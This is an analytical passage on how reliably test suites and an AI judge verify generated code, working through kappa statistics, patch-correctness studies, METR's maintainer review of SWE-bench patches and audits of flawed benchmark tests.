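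An average is a fair summary only if the groups could share the same kappa, so *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* treats checking this as the main purpose of such an analysis. A simple check divides each kappa's distance from the weighted average by that kappa's standard error, then adds up the squares. If the six true kappas were equal, the total would be about 5 on average. With the rough standard errors used earlier, it is 1.5, so the differences between the six kappas could easily be sampling error. The test is only approximate because the process and semantic judgements concern the same programs.

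Pooling the two tools within a stage barely changes kappa, because their base rates are similar. The pooled kappas are 0.84 for warnings, 0.83 for process and 0.79 for semantics, which match the averages of the two tools to two decimal places. Pooling also gives 200 items per stage, which narrows the intervals. The interval for semantics runs from about 0.69 to 0.88.

Pooling groups with different base rates makes sense when the judge's job includes telling those groups apart. Suppose a strong model writes mostly sound programs and a weak one mostly faulty programs. A judge that recognises this from the programs themselves is useful, and a kappa pooled over both models measures how well it sorts the whole collection, provided the sample has the same mix as the collection. But someone who wants to pick the best of several programs by the strong model needs the kappa for that model alone. In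 CheckerBench, the judge answers a different question at each of the three stages, and no user needs it to tell a false alarm from a well-planned program. A separate kappa for each stage is therefore more useful than a pooled one, and a single summary should be the average of the three.

### Comparing the judge with the annotators

He and colleagues also report how well the annotators agreed with each other and how often their votes split two to one:

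| | Judge and majority, Cohen's kappa | Among annotators, Fleiss' kappa | Split votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang, warnings | 0.861 | 0.867 | 7 of 100 |
| CodeQL, warnings | 0.821 | 0.835 | 10 of 100 |
| Clang, process | 0.806 | 0.852 | 9 of 100 |
| CodeQL, process | 0.852 | 0.883 | 6 of 100 |
| Clang, semantic | 0.760 | 0.800 | 14 of 100 |
| CodeQL, semantic | 0.813 | 0.832 | 11 of 100 |
| **All 600 items** | 0.852 | 0.872 | 57 of 600 |

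Pooling inflates the annotators' kappa too, from an average of 0.845 to 0.872. Both columns are lowest for Clang semantics, where the votes split most often. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared how 13 language models and three doctoral students classified texts from 14 political science studies. They also found that the models agreed less with people where people agreed less with each other. Clarifying a vague set of coding rules raised both kinds of agreement, so some of the judge's errors in CheckerBench may come from unclear criteria.

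The judge's kappa is lower than the annotators' in every row. The gaps are small, but they probably understate how far the judge falls short, because it was compared with the majority label while the annotators were compared with each other, and a majority label is usually more accurate than one individual's.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, showed how misleading this comparison can be. They used Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, on a task in which five people decided whether one sentence followed from another. Alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the majority and Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model seemed to match them. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's alpha was only 0.83, against 1.00 for the people. The model seemed equal overall because of the disputed items, where people necessarily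 agree little with each other.

It is fairer to compare each person with the combined label of the other raters, as suggested earlier for the CAD panel. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026, a different team from CheckerBench's) did this with six people's ratings of how well 400 messages explained the reason for a code change. GPT-4's alpha with the combined ratings was 0.75, higher than the people's 0.69 with each other, but slightly lower than the 0.78 between a single person and the combined ratings of the other five.

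CheckerBench's panel is too small for this method because the two remaining annotators can disagree and leave no majority. One can still estimate how often the judge agrees with an individual annotator. All three pairs of annotators agree on a unanimous vote and one pair agrees on a split vote, so the average agreement between two annotators is (543 + 57 / 3) / 600, or 93.7%.

The judge disagreed with the majority on 44 items. Let x be the number of those items on which the annotators had also split. On a split vote, the judge agrees with two annotators if it matches the majority and with one if it doesn't. Its average agreement with a single annotator is then

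[(499 + x) + (57 − x) × 2/3 + x × 1/3] / 600 = (537 + 2x/3) / 600

He and colleagues do not publish x, the number of split votes on which the judge gave the same label as the lone dissenter. It must lie between 0 and 44, so the judge's agreement with an average annotator is between 89.5% and 94.4%. To match the annotators' 93.7%, the judge would have to have sided with the dissenter on at least 38 split votes, or two thirds of them, which is unlikely. If it labelled the split votes at random, its agreement would be 92.7%. If it made errors no more often on split votes than on unanimous ones, its agreement would be about 90%. The judge's agreement with the annotators is therefore probably one to four percentage points below their agreement with each other.

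Looking only at the 57 split votes would make the judge seem better than people. By definition, two annotators agree on a third of those items on average, while a coin toss would agree with an annotator half the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tested this effect on code summaries. On the summaries that people disputed most, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 higher than the human baseline. When the researchers put a person in the judge's place and used the other raters to pick the disputed summaries, that person had a similar lead, 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, so the lead came from selecting items on which the reference raters disagreed.

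### What the full tables let a reader check

A reader given only the pooled kappa of 0.85 could not have found the lower average or noticed that it changes with the meaning of "positive". In the pooled table, 23 items are positive only for the judge and 21 only for the majority. A positive label counts against a program at the warning stage and in its favour at the other two, so 25 of these errors favour the program and 19 count against it. The judge may be slightly lenient, although a split this uneven could easily arise by chance.

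Leniency would matter most at the semantic stage, where the judge accepted 12 of the 69 programs that the majority rejected (17%, Wilson interval 10% to 28%). This rate is higher than one might expect from the kappa of 0.79. It isn't visible in the pooled table, which combines these wrong acceptances with warnings wrongly marked as false alarms.

A program must pass both the process and the semantic stage, and the counts don't show how the judge's errors at the two stages combine. On the 100 Clang programs, the judge made 8 process errors and 11 semantic errors. If each error changed the combined result of a different program, 19 results would be wrong. If every error was on a program that the judge correctly failed at the other stage, none would be wrong. For CodeQL, between 0 and 13 combined results could be wrong.

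Narrowing these ranges requires the labels for each program. He and colleagues recorded which model wrote each program, so the labels could also show whether Claude Opus 5 is more lenient than the annotators towards programs by Claude Opus 4.8. Both models are from the same company, and Claude Opus 4.8 has the benchmark's highest score, 45.33%.

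## Test suites compared with professional developers

Test suites are the usual verifier of generated code, and how accurate they seem depends on what the experts judge. In a 2019 study, developers judged whether a patch behaved like the original fix, and they rejected 152 of 187 patches that had passed their projects' tests. In a 2026 study, open-source maintainers judged whether they would merge a patch into their project's code. They rejected about 60% of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests, but also 32% of human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

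### Patches from automatic repair tools

Before language models, researchers built tools that searched for bug fixes by deleting, inserting or altering statements until a version of the program passed all the tests. Many of these versions were wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces some early errors to the software that ran the tests. In one setup for PHP, the patched interpreter was used to help decide whether its own tests passed.

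Researchers then either read the patches their own tools had produced or generated extra tests from the corrected program. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2019), Le, Bao and colleagues compared both methods with the labels of 35 professional developers. They randomly selected 189 patches from eight tools and split them among seven groups of five developers, so each developer labelled 27 patches, which took about an hour. The developers saw each generated patch next to the original fix and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether the two were equivalent.

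All five developers gave the same label to 118 patches, and a majority agreed on 187. The average kappa between pairs was 0.691, counting "I don't know" as a third label. Le and colleagues later asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority to look again, without telling them they had been in the minority. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's label. This suggests that mistakes caused more of the disagreement than ambiguous patches did, although eight replies is a small sample.

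| | Developers: correct | Developers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Project's own tests:** pass | 35 | 152 |
| **Tool authors:** correct | 33 | 10 |
| **Tool authors:** incorrect | 2 | 133 |
| **Tool authors:** undecided | 0 | 9 |
| **Generated tests:** pass | 35 | 101 |
| **Generated tests:** fail | 0 | 51 |

The authors' labels matched the developers' majority on 166 of 187 patches, or 88.8%, with a kappa of 0.697. But their errors mostly favoured the tools. The developers rejected 10 of the 43 patches the authors called correct, or 23% (Wilson interval 13% to 38%), and accepted only 2 of the 135 the authors called incorrect. One disputed patch was for a stopwatch. The original fix recorded a stop time only if the watch was running, while the generated patch recorded one only if none existed.

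The generated tests had the opposite weakness, missing most of the wrong patches. DiffTGen, which looks for inputs on which the generated patch and the original fix behave differently, caught 27. Randoop, a general test generator, caught 31. Together they caught 51 of the 152 wrong patches, so with "fail" as the positive class their recall was 34%. Their precision was 100%, because the developers also rejected every patch that failed the tests. Kappa was 0.075 for DiffTGen, 0.072 for Randoop and 0.146 for the two combined.

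That perfect precision is partly due to the study design. Patches were judged against the original fix by both the tests and the developers, so a valid repair with different behaviour would have counted as wrong for both. Correct patches can take other forms. In one study that Wu and colleagues describe, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their text from the developer's patch, and some changed a different part of the program.

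These labels also show how much the choice of chance-corrected measure can matter. For DiffTGen, Krippendorff's alpha is −0.336, while Cohen's kappa is 0.075. DiffTGen's tests accepted 86% of the patches, and the developers accepted 19%. Cohen's kappa keeps these rates separate, which gives a chance agreement of 0.28, just below the observed agreement of 0.33. Alpha, like Fleiss' kappa, pools them into a single rate of 52%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.50.

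The projects' own tests did worst, with a precision of only 19% for a pass. The tools had searched for patches that would pass exactly those tests. Wu and colleagues report that in the search spaces of two such tools, wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Newer benchmarks therefore hide the tests used for grading from the model.

### Maintainers review patches from SWE-bench

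SWE-bench takes its tasks from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request and the code, and writes a patch. The patch must pass hidden tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, as well as tests that passed both times, which check that nothing else has broken.

Tests written for one particular fix may reject other valid ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task. One serious objection was enough to remove a task, and at least one developer flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. That figure overstates how often a typical developer objected. If each developer independently flagged 27% of tasks, at least one of the three would flag about 61% (1 − 0.73³). OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks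 for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of these tests with maintainers' judgement. Two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted 32 (68%).

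METR divided all maintainer scores by this 68%. A model whose patches maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would therefore score 50%. On average, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted maintainer score and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted one. These two gaps are enough to work out the average acceptance rate, m, over all tasks:

m / 0.68 − m = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7, so m = 22.7%

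The average test score is then 57.6% (22.7 + 34.9), and maintainers accepted about 39% (22.7 / 57.6) of the patches that passed.

The number of passing patches was 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 for Claude Opus 4, 61 for GPT-5 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), maintainers rejected between half and two thirds of them, depending on the model. GPT-5 was at the worse end. Without it, the average adjusted gap falls from 24.2 to 20.6 points, so its own gap must be 5 × 24.2 − 4 × 20.6, or 38.6 points. The approximate acceptance rates are therefore:

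| | Patches that passed | Accepted | Accepted, divided by 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models | 204 | 42% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 27% | 40% |
| All five models | 265 | 39% | 58% |
| Merged human patches | 47 | 68% | 100% |

The adjusted gap also differed between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The difference between scikit-learn and pytest is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But one maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so these data can't show whether the stricter standards are the project's or that maintainer's.

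Five models are too few to show a trend. METR estimated that the adjusted maintainer score rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). Without GPT-5, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* found that a constant predicted the five merge rates better than a rising line, and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. A constant often predicts best with only five noisy points, so this is weak evidence against improvement. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later models may do better.

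### Blind to the source but not to the verdict

The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they could sometimes have guessed from its style. But METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, because the usual automatic checks could not run on old versions of the code.

In a mixed sample of passes and fails, knowing the verdict would bias the experts' labels towards it. Here nearly every patch had the same verdict, so knowing it couldn't help a maintainer tell one passing patch from another, but it could still raise the acceptance rate. A maintainer who believes that the tests have covered the basic behaviour may look less carefully for bugs, in which case 39% is too high. At METR's request, the maintainers also ignored the patches' lack of new tests, which made acceptance easier.

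The models were at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

### What dividing by 68% assumes

If experienced reviewers reject a third of the work that their own projects accepted, a model can't reasonably be expected to reach 100%. Dividing by the human rate allows for this. But it recovers the true share of mergeable patches only under certain conditions, which a short formula makes visible. Let q be the share of passing AI patches that are truly mergeable, s the chance that a maintainer accepts a mergeable patch, and f the chance that a maintainer accepts an unmergeable one. The share accepted is then

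q × s + (1 − q) × f

With s = 0.68 and f = 0, q is 0.394 / 0.68, or 0.58. If maintainers also accept 10% of unmergeable patches, q is (0.394 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 0.51, and if they accept 20%, it is 0.40. The adjustment with f = 0 corrects for good patches that maintainers reject but assumes that they never accept bad ones. That assumption can't be tested with the human patches, which were all good enough to merge once, but it could be tested with patches that contain deliberately planted faults.

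The value of s is also uncertain. The estimate of 0.68 counts all 15 rejections of human patches as mistakes, but some may have been correct by today's standards, since the projects merged those patches years ago. The true s would then be higher, and the adjustment would make the AI patches look better than they are. But maintainers may also have accepted some of the merged patches because they recognised them. If the acceptance rate without recognition were 60%, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 to 20 points. Maintainers might also be stricter with good patches that look AI-written, and s would not reflect this because it was measured on human patches.

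Sampling error adds to this. The Wilson interval for 32 out of 47 is 54% to 80%, which gives an adjusted gap of about 15 to 29 points. METR's published standard error of 2.7 points does not include the uncertainty in the baseline. Even with a gap of about 15 points, the tests pass many more patches than the maintainers accept.

### Few failed patches

The maintainers reviewed almost only patches that had passed the tests, so the study mainly measures precision. For its main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which fixes recall at 100%. Any audit limited to accepted items has this form of verification bias.

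The 31 failed patches are the only check on the assumption. They covered 27 tasks, and on one of those (3.7%) the tests had rejected a valid patch. The Wilson interval is 1% to 18%, and even that is too narrow, because the patches came from a pilot and a later check, not from a random draw. About 200 patches failed in total. If maintainers would have accepted 3.7% of them, the full table is roughly:

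| | Maintainers accept | Maintainers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests pass** | 104 | 161 | 265 |
| **Tests fail** | 7 | 193 | 200 |

Precision is 39%, recall 94%, specificity 55% and kappa about 0.33. Given the interval's limits, recall could be anywhere from 74% to 99%. A random sample of 100 failed patches would have narrowed this range considerably but would have required about a third more reviewing.

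### Audits of tests that reject correct solutions

METR thought it reasonable to assume that the tests wrongly rejected few solutions, partly because OpenAI's developers had already removed tasks with unfair tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had reported that this screening missed many such tasks. OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned.

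One task is to make a code-diagramming program read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Another task is described as fixing one bug, a missing root in a calculation, but its tests also check for two other bugs that the original patch fixed.

OpenAI's 59.4% and METR's 3.7% can both be right because they measure different things. OpenAI counted flawed tasks among those that a model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. METR counted failed patches that a maintainer would accept. That figure can be low even when many tasks are flawed, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be bad.

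The two results are compatible. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If they are spread evenly over the projects, about 16 of METR's 95 tasks are flawed, which accounts for 78 attempts by the five models. Even if all 78 failed, they would be 39% of the 200 failures. If maintainers accepted 39% of those patches, the same rate as for passing ones, the false-reject share would be about 15%, within the 1% to 18% interval. Recall would then be about 78%, so assuming no wrong rejections may considerably overstate the tests' recall.

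Unfair tests can also pass the wrong patches. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. A pass on such a task partly measures whether the answer was in the model's training data.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark, while a parallel review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. The engineers most often complained that the tests were too weak for 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so for 4.1%. The engineers did not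 review the other 445 tasks, so the 34.1% excludes any faults that the filter missed.

The filter used failed attempts as evidence, which makes over-strict tests easier to find than lenient ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* instead audited 100 randomly chosen problems and found that lenient tests were the most common fault. Some tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. A sample of failures mainly reveals wrong rejections and a sample of passes mainly reveals wrong acceptances, so neither can show which error is more common.

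Some flagged tasks can be kept, with or without edits. Engineers working on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) discarded 89 of 200 flagged tasks, edited 68 and left 43 unchanged. When a hidden test checked behaviour that the description had omitted, they added the behaviour to the description and did not change the test.

### Working code and mergeable code

A maintainer may reject a patch because it doesn't work, or because it works but the project doesn't want it in that form. SWE-bench's tests check only whether the patch works. METR asked maintainers for the main reason they rejected each patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, its code quality was poor, or something else. Poor quality includes verbose code and code that doesn't follow the project's conventions.

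The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality, while GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR described functional errors as "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

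Studies that looked only for functional errors suggest how large that share might be. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one that found 7.8% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified to be wrong, and another that found 12.75% in an older set of 251 patches. Stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026) rejected about a fifth of the patches that had previously passed, though such tests can also reject correct code. If 8% to 20% of the patches in METR's study were wrong, functional errors would account for about 4 to 11 of the 34.9 points in the unadjusted gap, or between an eighth and a third of it. The rest would come from quality, convention and the maintainers' inconsistency. The estimate is rough because the error rates come from other models' patches and a maintainer may notice bugs that no test exposes.

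By these figures, the same kind of test suite has a precision of 80% to 92% for identifying code that works and 39% for identifying code that a maintainer would merge.

The remaining rejections were not all matters of taste. The maintainers' estimates of progress allow a finer division. When METR counted every patch that was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable as a success, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Assuming that every accepted patch was above 80%, the passing patches divide as follows:

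| | AI patches | Merged human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 39% | 68% |
| Rejected, at least 80% of the way | 19% | 17% |
| Rejected, less than 80% of the way | 41% | 15% |

Maintainers rejected nearly acceptable patches about equally often in both groups. The AI patches did worse because many more of them needed substantial work, which would include both fixing bugs and rewriting code that already ran correctly.

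Recording only the main reason hides patches that have both kinds of fault. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller, earlier study, scored core functionality, tests, documentation, formatting and other quality problems separately. It used much larger changes, averaging over 500 lines instead of about 17. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of those tasks, but none of the passing patches that METR reviewed was ready to merge. With separate scores, a reader can compare the tests with the functional label alone, then see what the other requirements add.

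Tests can check some of those requirements. In one discussion that *SWE-Gate* (2026) draws on, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, had to change a new feature so that existing programs would keep working. A patch could implement the feature, pass its functional test and still break those programs. The benchmark tests such requirements separately from the feature. Verbose code and poor naming are harder to detect with tests and still require a human reviewer or an AI judge.

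A merge does not prove that code works either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes that coding agents wrote and maintainers merged. Nine brought no significant speedup or made the program slower on its main workload, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. If the merge decision is the reference label, a test suite that correctly rejected one of those nine fixes would be marked as wrong.
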